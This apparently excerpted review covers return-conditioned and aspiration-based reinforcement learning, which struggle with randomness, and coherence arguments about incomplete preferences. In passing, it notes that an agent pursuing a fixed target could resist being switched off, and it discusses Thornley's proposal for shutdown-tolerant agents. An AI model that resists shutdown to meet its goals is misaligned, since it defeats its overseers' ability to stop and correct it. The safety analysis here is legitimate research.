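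The paper's main text misprints the transition probabilities. It gives action 0 a probability of 1 − α for both staying in state 0 and leaving it, and these do not add up to 1. The probability of staying should be α. The derivation in the appendix confirms that the final policy chooses the matching action with probability α, which is 0.6 here.

For other values of α, the loss in the success rate is (1 − α)(2α − 1). It is 8 percentage points when α is 0.6 or 0.9, peaks at 12.5 points when α is 0.75, and drops below 1 point when α is 0.99. There is no loss when α is 1, because the environment is then deterministic.

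The same thing happens with return vectors. If finishing in state 0 gives a return of (1,0) and finishing in state 1 gives (0,1), the two requested returns are points on a Pareto front.

Always taking the most likely action would restore the 60% success rate here, but only because both requests are equally common. When one request is more common, its episodes can lead the agent to choose the wrong action for the rarer one. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 requests were for state 1. Then 120 episodes would reach state 0 through action 0, and 320 would reach it through action 1. A network asked for state 0 would favour action 1, which succeeds only 40% of the time.

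Štrupl and colleagues prove a more general result for the last step of an episode. If two goals have no best action in common, and every action has some chance of reaching each goal, repeated training cannot converge to the optimal policies. This is because the network starts from the same mixture of recorded actions for both goals, and it can remove an action completely only if that action never reaches the goal.

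### Where conditioning on returns is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which an agent comes close to the return it asks for. It applies to tasks of H steps with a single reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and assumes unlimited data and a network that can learn the recorded behaviour exactly. The conditions are:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α_f of recorded episodes have the requested return.
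- For every state and action, the reward and next state are fixed, except with probability at most ε.
- The agent subtracts each reward from its target.

The agent's average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α_f + 2) × H².

In a 10-step task with ε = 0.001 and a maximum return of 10 points, the limit on the shortfall is 1.2 points if a tenth of the episodes have the requested return. If only a hundredth do, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing. When ε is zero, the agent always achieves the requested return as long as the data contain it, even if the starting state is random.

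Return vectors make the first condition harder to meet, because an episode has to match the request on every objective. If the return on each objective takes ten equally common values and is independent of the others, a tenth of episodes match a request on one objective, but only a thousandth match a request on three.

Even when outcomes don't depend on luck, conditioning on a return can require far too much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem in which a good first action leads to rewards of 1 and a bad one leads to rewards of 0.5. The recorded agent keeps collecting rewards with probability 0.1 per step in the good branch and 0.5 in the bad one. A total of 3 is about 16 times as likely to come from the bad branch, so a request for 3 favours the bad action. In episodes of H steps, only a request for more than H/2 rules out the bad branch, and at most one episode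 in 10^(H/2) has such a return. With 20 steps, the program would need about ten billion episodes. Methods that learn the value of each step avoid this problem because they can combine steps from different episodes.

Their experiments showed the same weakness. When a simulated object had to cross a ring of penalties to reach its goal, few if any random episodes had a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to get one. The agents did well when the reward rose steadily towards the goal. On most of the standard datasets, methods that estimate values did better than return conditioning. Return conditioning compared most favourably with them on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where the data were good but covered few situations.

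Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens over many rounds of training. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and ignore errors from limited data or imperfect networks. If the environment is close enough to a deterministic one, the agent's success rate is close to optimal after any fixed number of rounds. For training that continues forever, they prove this in two cases:

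- Training episodes start from all the combinations of state, goal and remaining time that matter for success.
- In the nearby deterministic environment, there is only one best action for each of these combinations.

Neither condition is necessary if the program mixes a little random behaviour into the policy after each round. Results can be unstable when the environment is further from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues give examples in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities causes a large jump in the success rate.

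Even in the simulated Belgian epidemic, where chance had only a small effect from week to week, Reymond and colleagues found that the largest gap between the best known front and the agent's solutions was 0.085 in the random version of the model, compared with 0.056 in the deterministic version. The noise they added to the recorded returns would not help in Space Traders, where a return of (1,0) with a little noise still corresponds to two teleports.

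### Replacing returns with averages

Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's original proposal already recommended using expected returns in random environments. However, it is hard to decide which episodes to average. A single episode's return depends partly on luck, but averaging all the episodes that passed through a given state would mix the results of good and bad decisions.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups episodes by the agent's behavior, ignoring differences due to chance. It is based on a theorem that an agent can reliably reach a goal only if the goal contains no information about the environment's random outcomes beyond what is in the agent's earlier states and actions. A return of (1,0) in Space Traders doesn't meet this condition, because teleport works 85% of the time overall but worked every time in the episodes that returned (1,0).

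ESPER has three stages:

1. A network assigns each episode to a group. Its training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help a second network to predict the environment's next state.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains a return-conditioned policy in the usual way, with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

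In the gambling example, each ideal group contains one action. The safe action then has a label of 1, and the gamble has a label of −2.5 even in winning episodes.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this problem and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of never using the rightmost column. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent scored 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average score over three runs, out of a maximum of 1. CQL is conservative Q-learning, the value-based method compared earlier with the decision transformer.

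| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the return-conditioned agent in Connect Four, and its text says the agent never averaged more than 0.2. ESPER is clearly ahead on either figure. ESPER also came much closer to its target scores. In the game 2048, users could set its win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps brought ESPER closer to its targets but did not improve the decision transformer.

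ESPER makes training more complicated and less stable because it trains two networks against each other, and its results depend on the settings. It also needs a good model of how the environment behaves. If the second network predicts poorly, it cannot detect groups that still contain information about luck. There are many ways to group the same data, so performance can vary between runs.

### Changing the labels or the definition of success

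*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists two other approaches to randomness alongside ESPER. Dichotomy of Control separates what the agent controls from what it does not, and another method conditions on advantages instead of returns. Conditioning on advantages could repeat the original mistake in Space Traders, because advantages compare the routes from planet B without counting the trips that never reached it.

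The two-state example has a simpler solution. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating relabelled episodes does not always improve a policy, but that a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions. In the two-state example, it is enough to learn only from episodes that reached the state they were asked to reach. An optimal agent then has 300 examples of action 0 for state 0 and none of action 1, so it stays optimal. An agent that starts at random picks the matching action 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten. The drawback is that this discards every failed attempt, and learning from failures was one of the main attractions of relabelling.

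*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating successful episodes never makes a policy worse if success is defined correctly. The fall from 0.60 to 0.52 is consistent with this result. With relabelling, the network imitates the agent's average behaviour across both requests, which reaches any given state with a probability of only 0.50, so 0.52 is an improvement on that average.

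But the improvement can be very small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded agent chose them equally often. Imitating its successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible gain.

Designers often speed up learning by counting only high returns as successes. Russo tests this with 100 actions that return between 0 and 1. One reliably returns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. By a rough calculation, the reliable action returns more than 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical volatile one, so a threshold of 0.8 favours the reliable action. But it returns more than 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a volatile one, so a threshold of 0.99 favours the volatile actions despite their lower average.

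Russo's safe alternative scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so improving one improves the other.

A designer with several objectives and a known utility function could do the same with each episode's utility. In the two-step fairness example, (4,4) would always count as a success, and (8,0) and (0,8) never would. An agent that remembers its first reward would then learn the right choice at the second step. This method works for ESR but not for SER with a non-linear utility, and it prevents the user from choosing a trade-off after training.

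*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses the shortage of good episodes. Its method works backwards through the data and replaces each recorded return with the best return the agent could still get after the recorded action, using only actions found in the data. One pass lets the agent switch once from one recorded episode to a better one. With several objectives there is often no single best return, so the method would need a utility function or a set of labels for each step. In a random environment the labels would also have to be averages, because the highest recorded return may again be due to luck.

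### Average targets for several objectives

These repairs were designed for a single reward or goal. Yang and colleagues' FP2, the multi-objective method from November 2026, still conditions on the return vector that each recorded episode went on to collect. This does little harm in the nearly deterministic robot tasks where they tested it. But its second training stage uses only the best episodes, so in a random environment it would train mostly on the luckiest ones.

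Grouping episodes as ESPER does could give Space Traders accurate labels, but only if each group includes its share of the failed trips. Suppose 3,000 recorded episodes take Direct from A, 300 fail on the way out, and the 2,700 that reach B split evenly among the three routes home. If the Direct-Indirect group contains only its 900 completed trips, its average return is (1,−16), which leaves out the risk of failing on the way out. The group also needs a third of the failures, even though those traders never chose a route home. Adding these 100 episodes, each worth (0,−1), brings the average to (0.9,−14.5), the plan's true average return. ESPER can assign episodes to groups at random, so it could in principle learn to divide the failures this way.

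A user could then ask for (0.9,−14.5), but the agent would still need a new way to update its target. When the trader reaches B, subtracting the reward of (0,−6) from the target leaves (0.9,−8.5). The average returns from B are (1,−10) for Indirect, (0.9,−7.9) for Direct and (0.85,0) for Teleport. Direct is the closest match, so the agent would take it and succeed in only 81% of all episodes.

Subtraction fails because the original target allowed for the 10% of trips that never reach B. Once the trader has arrived, the target should rise to (1,−10), the chosen plan's average return from there. The agent could remember its group and look up that group's average at each new state. The games in Paster and colleagues' experiments give a reward only at the end, so they do not test how to combine average targets with rewards along the way. Aspiration-based planning handles this by giving each possible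 next state its own target, chosen so that the targets average to the original one.

Average targets also hide bad individual episodes, as in the earlier coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8). They are therefore unsuitable for ESR with a non-linear utility.

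## Aspiration-based planning: meeting a target on average

An agent that knows the probabilities in its environment can divide an average target among the possible outcomes of an action, instead of subtracting the reward it receives from the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) turns this idea into a planning algorithm for several objectives.

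The target, called an aspiration, is a set of acceptable average return vectors, and the agent's own average return has to fall inside it. In one example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The user describes the set with linear limits like these, so it is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The components of the return vector don't have to measure things the user wants more of. The set can also be a single point, which is the easiest case to follow.

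### Splitting a target among possible outcomes

Suppose an agent is about to take an action with a target e. Each possible next state s′ has a probability P(s′), comes with a reward r(s′), and receives its own target e(s′). The agent keeps to the original target if

Σ P(s′) × [r(s′) + e(s′)] = e.

*Aspiration-Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* (2024), an earlier post from the same research project, illustrates this with a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. Public transport gets it to the market two-thirds of the time, and otherwise it comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Choosing public transport can yield anything from 2 to 4 apples on average, and the target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way along that range. If the robot reaches the market, its new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If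 it doesn't, the new target is 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. Subtracting the rewards received so far from the target would have left it at 2.5 in the market, since the robot has no apples yet.

We can apply the same rule to Space Traders, which Dima and colleagues don't discuss, using its published probabilities. Let the target be (0.9,−14.5), the average return of the best deterministic plan, Direct-Indirect. The Direct route from A has an average reward of (0,−5.5), which leaves (0.9,−9) for the rest of the trip. Failed trips end at once, so all of this must come from the 90% of trips that reach B, and they must average (0.9,−9)/0.9 = (1,−10) from there.

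| Outcome of Direct | Probability | Reward received | New target | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trader reaches B | 0.9 | (0,−6) | (1,−10) | (0.9,−14.4) |
| Pirates stop the trader | 0.1 | (0,−1) | (0,0) | (0,−0.1) |
| Average | – | (0,−5.5) | (0.9,−9) | (0.9,−14.5) |

The new target at B equals the average return of the Indirect route, so the agent completes the right plan. Subtracting the received reward instead led it to take Direct.

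The target also gives the agent information that its past rewards lack. As *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* points out, those rewards describe only the branch that the agent followed. Bryce and colleagues' example has a rare branch and a common one. The agent reaches the rare branch with the same state and past rewards in both versions of the example, but the right choice there differs between them. Splitting the best plan's average return between the branches gives the rare branch a target of 50% success at a cost of 10 in the original version and 100% at a cost of 50 in the changed one, so the agent chooses correctly in both.

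An agent that splits its target in this way has to remember the current target, but it doesn't need to receive rewards after training. It only has to recognise which state it has reached, because its model already contains the average rewards. This avoids the need for reward sensors that Vamplew and Foale describe. However, the agent can't correct for a lucky or unlucky reward that isn't reflected in the state.

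### Which averages the agent can reach

Before the agent can split a target, it has to know which averages are possible. Dima and colleagues call the set of average future returns that the agent can still achieve from a state the state's feasibility set. Each action has one too. The program calculates them backwards from the end of the episode:

- At the end, only a return of zero is possible.
- For an action, the program adds each next state's reward to that state's feasibility set and averages the results, using the transition probabilities.
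- For a state, it includes everything the agent can reach by mixing actions at random.

At planet B, mixing the three routes gives a triangle with corners at (1,−10), (0.9,−7.9) and (0.85,0). To get the feasibility set for taking Direct from A, the program multiplies each corner by 0.9 and adds (0,−5.5). The new corners are (0.9,−14.5), (0.81,−12.61) and (0.765,−5.5). The target is one of these corners, so after taking Direct from A, only Indirect from B can meet it. The triangles for the other two routes from A do not contain the target.

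The whole feasibility set at A has six corners, because the average returns of three of the nine deterministic policies lie inside it. In larger problems, these sets can have too many corners to store, so Dima and colleagues replace each set with a simplex, which is a line segment for one objective, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. With d objectives, a simplex has d + 1 corners, and each corner is the average return of one "reference policy". They prove that every feasible target has suitable reference policies that are deterministic and depend only on the state.

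The trader can use Indirect-Indirect, Indirect-Direct and Teleport-Teleport as reference policies. The triangle whose corners are their average returns contains (0.9, −14.5) but not (0.85, −8.5), the average return of Teleport-Indirect, so a user who wanted that return would need other reference policies.

The same policies also provide the simplices for every later state and action. To pass on a target, the program expresses it as a mixture of the corners of the action's simplex, then takes the same mixture of the corresponding corners in the next state. For example, (0.8325,−10) is halfway between two corners of Direct's triangle, the one for going home by Indirect and the one for going home by Teleport. At B, the corresponding corners are (1,−10) and (0.85,0), so the new target is halfway between them, at (0.925,−5).

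Passing on a whole set is harder, because acceptable choices in separate branches can combine into an average outside the original set. Dima and colleagues pass on only the centre of the set in this way, then place a copy of the set around each new centre and shrink any copy that extends outside the next state's simplex. The average stays inside the original set because averaging copies of a convex shape gives the same shape again. They also describe a version that cuts off the part outside the simplex instead of shrinking the copy. This preserves more of the set but can add up to d + 1 new sides at every step.

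### Choosing an action without maximising

Several actions can usually help to meet a target. In the main version of the algorithm, the agent chooses as follows:

1. It picks one action by any method the designer likes.
2. For each corner of the current state's simplex, it picks a balancing action. This action's simplex has to touch the line from the centre of the target set to that corner.
3. It shifts the target set into the simplex of each chosen action, and shrinks the set if necessary.
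4. It finds probabilities for these actions that keep the average of their targets inside the original set, while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
5. It draws an action with these probabilities and remembers that action's target.

If the trader's free choice is Direct, the target already lies in Direct's triangle, so the agent always takes it. If the free choice is Teleport, which never succeeds more than 85% of the time, the agent sometimes has to take Indirect to compensate.

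In the apple example, if the robot's free choice is to walk to the market, it always arrives and has to buy at least three apples. It can balance this to an average of 2.5 by walking with probability 5/6 and staying at home otherwise.

A smaller target set gives the agent more freedom now, since smaller sets are easier to fit together, but less freedom later. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking the set gradually. Over ten steps, for example, it loses a tenth of its original area at each step and ends as a single point.

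### The guarantee and the running time

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average return falls inside the aspiration set under these conditions:

- The agent's model gives the correct transition probabilities and average rewards.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can never return to a state it has left.
- The aspiration set at the start lies within the reference simplex, or the agent can narrow it to a part that does.
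- The simplices are not flattened, as a triangle would be if its corners lay on one line.

A designer can meet the second condition in any task with a deadline by adding the time step to the state. This doesn't work for White's example, which has no deadline because the agent goes on choosing forever. Space Traders violates the last condition at B, where each route has only one possible average, but the agent can handle this by mixing the routes.

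Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. This is much faster than comparing every policy, since an agent with two objectives needs only three reference policies. During the episode, choosing an action takes time on the order of d⁴ × |A| if the target set is a simplex, where d is the number of objectives and |A| is the number of actions. Doubling the number of objectives can therefore multiply the time per step by 16.

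Finding the reference policies is the one step with no proven limit on how much computation it needs. The program computes policies one at a time, each aimed in a direction that should help surround the target, and stops when the target lies between them. Dima and colleagues tested this on random problems with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, which gives over a million possible endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of objectives d from one to eight. The average number of policies tried was always below 2d + 1, which is 17 for eight objectives. Real problems may be harder, especially if the target is close to the edge of the feasibility set, where few policies lie beyond it.

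The only other experiment is a single episode on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent moves for ten steps and each square gives two random rewards. The target set shrank smoothly to a point that was still inside the original set. Dima and colleagues did not compare their agent with any other method, so the main evidence for the design is the proof.

### The case for agents that do not maximise

The algorithm was designed for safety by SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. If an objective function leaves out something people care about, an agent that maximises the function may sacrifice that thing for a slightly higher score. *Aspiration-Based Designs 1: Informal Introduction* (2024) doubts that people can agree on a function that is safe to maximise, write it down precisely, and check that an agent follows it. The project therefore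 works from the hypothesis that advanced agents should not maximise any function of the state or history of the world. It also assumes that designers should program the decision rule directly instead of letting it emerge from training. Both hypotheses are provisional, and the post does not try to prove them.

A target rules out maximising only if it has an upper limit below the highest achievable amount. A target of "at least" a certain amount allows maximising, because an agent that gets as much as possible also meets it. Dima and colleagues add that even if the original target has no effective upper limit, the targets for later states often gain one as the sets shrink.

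Many policies can meet the same target, so the designer can favour those with safer actions. One criterion Dima and colleagues propose is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

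They recommend that the agent choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × g), where g is an action's risk score and β sets how strongly the score matters. If β = 1 and the agent has two actions with scores of 0 and 1, it chooses the first 73% of the time. They advise against always choosing the action with the lowest score, since the score may be wrong too.

Simple scores can easily lead to the extreme actions they should prevent. Suppose an agent has seven days to collect 14 apples, and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it always tries to keep its target near the middle of what is still feasible, it picks six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. If it prefers to do as little as possible each day, it waits for four days and then has to pick two, six and six. Both rules lead to two days of picking at the maximum rate. Scores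 that take later steps into account may do better, but they require more computation. Dima and colleagues did not test in their experiments whether their safety criteria make behaviour safer.

A limited target also doesn't remove conflicts with people. An agent that has to make a fixed number of items could still resist being switched off, because shutdown would make it miss its target. Choosing at random among adequate plans gives little protection if many of those plans are harmful, so much of the protection has to come from the safety criteria.

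Heitzig's later research allows some maximising. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that a robot should favour actions that increase people's ability to achieve their goals, now and later. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes each action's probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q measures the long-term effect on human power. An action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is twice as likely when β = 1 and 32 times as likely when β = 5. The paper recommends against full maximisation because the robot's model may be wrong and the measure will probably miss some aspects of power. It also considers using human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding any decrease, but warns that this may be impossible to satisfy.

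### Wrong models, bad episodes and poorly chosen targets

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. Suppose the trader believes that Direct succeeds 90% of the time from A, but the true figure is 80%. It still passes a target of (1,−10) to planet B and takes Indirect home. Its average return is then (0.8,−13) instead of (0.9,−14.5), and a single episode is not enough to detect the mistake.

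The SatisfIA researchers started with learning, but then chose to assume a good model and leave learning for later, because this simplifies the design. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* (2023), a report on an internship supervised by Heitzig, found promising results when the agent chose repeatedly among a few options with random rewards, but the method fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues say an agent could learn the reference policies and their average returns from experience, and that preliminary results with one objective are encouraging. Some of their safety criteria would still require the agent to learn the transition probabilities.

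Even with a perfect model, an agent can meet an average target through a mixture of bad episodes. *Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm* gives the example of an agent meant to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet this target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. In Space Traders, the agent could reach (0.9, −14.5) by following Teleport-Indirect in about 52% of episodes, Indirect-Indirect in 26% and Indirect-Direct in 22%. Successful trips would then take 10, 20 or 22 units of time, instead of the 16 they always take under Direct-Indirect.

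The project mainly addresses this by keeping each action's target as close as possible to the current one. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should buy one in total. If it rescales its target for each action, it tosses a coin every day and buys zero, one or two apples in total with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If it changes the target only when an action requires it, it always buys exactly one. Dima and colleagues also show how to calculate the variance of the return, so that the agent can favour actions that reduce it.

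A designer can also treat a bad outcome as a separate objective. Dima and colleagues note that if a reward is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the event's probability, which the aspiration set can limit. In the two-step fairness example, an average target of (4,4) still permits a coin toss at the second step. Requiring zero probability that one person gets nothing forces the agent to even out the totals. It can do so only if its state includes the accumulated reward, so this solution needs an augmented state as well as an average target.

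Someone also has to choose the target. For routine tasks, a simple rule may be enough. The household in the apple example eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep five in reserve, so it asks for 26 minus the number it already has. The planner can also use the feasibility sets to detect an impossible target before the agent starts. A trader who wants a 90% success rate needs at least 13 units of time on average, even with randomising, so the planner can reject a target of (0.9, −12), which allows only 12.

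A feasible target can still be a poor one. An agent that has to achieve exactly (0.9, −14.5) will not use the mixture of Teleport-Indirect and Indirect-Indirect that is better on both objectives. If the user instead asks for at least 90% success in at most 14.5 units of time, the mixture becomes acceptable, but the agent has no reason to prefer it. The user can avoid this by setting the target closer to the Pareto front, but fewer policies can meet such a target, so there are fewer from which to choose a safe one.

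## Whether commitment turns a multi-objective agent into a maximizer of one utility

Aspiration-based planners commit to a target without maximizing anything. According to the coherence argument, which is well known in AI safety, an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility, the average of a single utility function over the possible outcomes. Capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, so by this reasoning they will end up acting like maximizers of one utility. If this is right, commitment is a roundabout way of giving a multi-objective agent a single objective, because commitment is meant to prevent dominated results.

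### Whether a theorem supports the argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem connects dominated strategies to expected utility in this way. People often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) state it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent's ranking of lotteries matches the average of some utility function if and only if it meets four conditions:

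- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

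This theorem is not about dominated strategies. Thornley notes that another commonly cited result, the complete class theorem, is about them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades in which an agent that violates one of the conditions ends up worse off. These arguments need further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

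Completeness is the condition that an agent with several objectives may not meet. Suppose the agent has no preference between a vehicle that scores (3,1) for speed and safety and one that scores (1,3). If it were indifferent, it would prefer the first vehicle once that vehicle's score rose to (3.1,1). An agent that goes only by dominance would still have no preference, so it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap, because it would have to give both versions of the fast vehicle the same number as the safe one, even though one version is better than the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to align AI systems generally hides such gaps, because people have to choose one of two options and can't call them incomparable.

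The swaps from vehicle A to B to C are a money pump for agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley answers that an agent can follow a rule of never settling on an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, such an agent refuses C, because A dominates C. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it has no preference between B and C.

### Remembering what the agent turned down

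This rule uses information that the accumulated reward doesn't contain. Suppose two agents both hold vehicle B and have the same accumulated reward, (1,3). One gave up A to get B, while the other started with B and never had access to A. If someone offers them C, the first agent should refuse, but the second may accept.

A list of rejected options isn't always enough either, because the agent has to know what it has collected so far to compare a future reward with a rejected total. It can shorten the list by deleting every option that another rejected option dominates, but with many objectives the list may still be long. A return-conditioned agent stores only its target, which is simpler but leaves it less freedom. For example, an agent with a target of (1,3) stops at B, whereas Thornley's rule would allow a later swap to (0,5).

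When outcomes are uncertain, the rule against choosing something worse than a rejected option works only if the agent compares whole policies from the start of the episode. In Space Traders, a trader who takes Direct from planet A rejects the Teleport-Indirect policy. Taking Direct again from B would make the whole policy worse than Teleport-Indirect on both success and time, so the rule forbids it. But if the trader ignores trips that fail before reaching B, Direct succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Teleport-Indirect, so the rule permits it even though the trader remembers the rejected policy.

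### Whether agents will fill in their missing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to remove them. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and either can veto a trade. Their utilities, with David's first, are (1,2) for mushroom, (2,3) for pepperoni and (3,1) for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy first and John ranks it last.

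A simplified version shows what they can gain. Half the time the pair has mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and half the time it has anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. The pair has four possible plans.

| Mushroom for anchovy | Anchovy for pepperoni | Average utility (David, John) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| refuse | refuse | (2,1.5) |
| accept | refuse | (3,1) |
| refuse | accept | (1.5,2.5) |
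| accept | accept | (2.5,2) |

With vetoes, John blocks the first trade and David blocks the second, so they get (2,1.5). Both would do better if they agreed in advance to accept both trades. They would then act as if they shared one ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

The agreement may have to be random, because accepting every trade can leave one of them worse off. If the second offer is three times as common as the first, accepting every trade lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if David gives up his veto with probability one-third, his average rises to 2.75 and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Anchovy is then as common as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind in their preferences will tend to commit to more complete ones, and that only the preferences of a utility maximizer are stable.

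They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and name several weaknesses. For instance, David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement. The two may also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no set of probabilities that suits both.

The table suggests a more basic objection. A pair that compares the four plans in advance only has to rule out refusing both trades. It doesn't have to rank the other three plans, since none of them is dominated. Thornley similarly replies that the loss comes from vetoing trades one at a time, and that an agent can avoid it by comparing whole sequences of trades.

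Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated plans. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent looks at the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that no other plan in this set strictly dominated earlier. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For agents that make a new plan at every step, it also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but it doesn't need this assumption for agents that work backwards from the end.

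Petersen also considers options that the agent didn't foresee. These can force it to choose as if it had filled some gaps in its preferences, but he proves a limit on how far this can go. The proof assumes that options fall into groups, with every pair comparable within a group and no pair comparable across groups. Return vectors usually don't form such groups. For example, (1,1) is comparable with both (3,1) and (1,3), which are not comparable with each other. The limit therefore doesn't generally apply to an agent that ranks return vectors by dominance, although the main result does.

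In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent merely fills all its preferential gaps at the start, since it then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit its plan. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable when the agent chose, and that it might pick a different one if it faced the same choice again. Both descriptions fit the pizza example. Once the pair decides to accept both trades, it behaves like one person with a full ranking, but it had no such ranking beforehand. This difference hardly matters for avoiding waste, but it matters more for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being switched off. Wentworth argues that the agent's behavior after it has chosen is what counts for that proposal.

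### Expected utility with a memory

An ESR agent on an augmented state is an expected-utility maximizer in the full sense. It ranks policies by their average utility, so its ranking meets all four conditions. But its single utility applies to whole return vectors, and ordinary per-step rewards can't always express such a utility.

Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that such rewards require. Without discounting, the condition is that an agent facing two equally likely futures must not care which one an extra step comes before. The smaller-total utility breaks it. Suppose the futures pay (4,0) and (0,4), and the extra step pays (4,0). If the step comes before the first future, the totals are (8,0) or (0,4), and both have a utility of 0. If it comes before the second, the totals are (4,0) or (4,4), for an average utility of 2. Discounting doesn't help. Rewarding each change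 in utility, as *AETDICE* does, still works, but it can require a memory of the entire history when the utility depends on more than the return vector.

Even this agent can appear to follow a dominated strategy when judged by average rewards. If its utility is the smaller of its two reward totals, it prefers a sure (3,3) to a coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8), although the toss has a higher average on both objectives.

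An agent that aims for an average return of (4,4) accepts a fair coin toss between (8,0) and (0,8) but rejects either outcome if it is certain. No expected-utility maximizer can rank a lottery above all of its outcomes, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of their utilities and can't exceed the highest one.

### Keeping to a plan

SER with a non-linear utility also violates the independence condition, as in Space Traders. A trader starting at planet B would choose Direct over Indirect. But if both options carry an added 10% chance of being stopped by pirates on the way out, Direct no longer meets the threshold, and the trader prefers Indirect. The trader's preferences are complete, so gaps don't cause this violation, and Petersen's result doesn't help.

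The best deterministic plan, Direct-Indirect, therefore requires the trader to make a choice at B that it would not make if it were deciding anew there. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) distinguishes three ways to deal with such conflicts, and each leads to a different result in Space Traders.

| Way of choosing | Policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
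| Naive: plan at A, then plan again at B | Direct-Direct | Misses the threshold |
| Consistent: predict the choice at B, then choose at A | Indirect-Direct | Direct-Indirect dominates it |
| Precommitted: plan at A and keep to it | Direct-Indirect | Fastest deterministic plan that meets the threshold |

Ordinary Q-learning chooses in the second way, which economists call sophisticated choice. Jaffray (2013) shows in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that sophisticated choice can also cost a gambler money. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The gambler can take a bet now that pays a small sure bonus, plus 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Or the gambler can see the coin first and then bet on the matching colour for twice the bonus. Waiting and betting as planned pays more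 whatever happens. But the gambler dislikes unknown odds, and foresees that after the toss a bet on red, with its known chance of one-third, will look better even without a bonus, and so takes the first bet with its smaller bonus.

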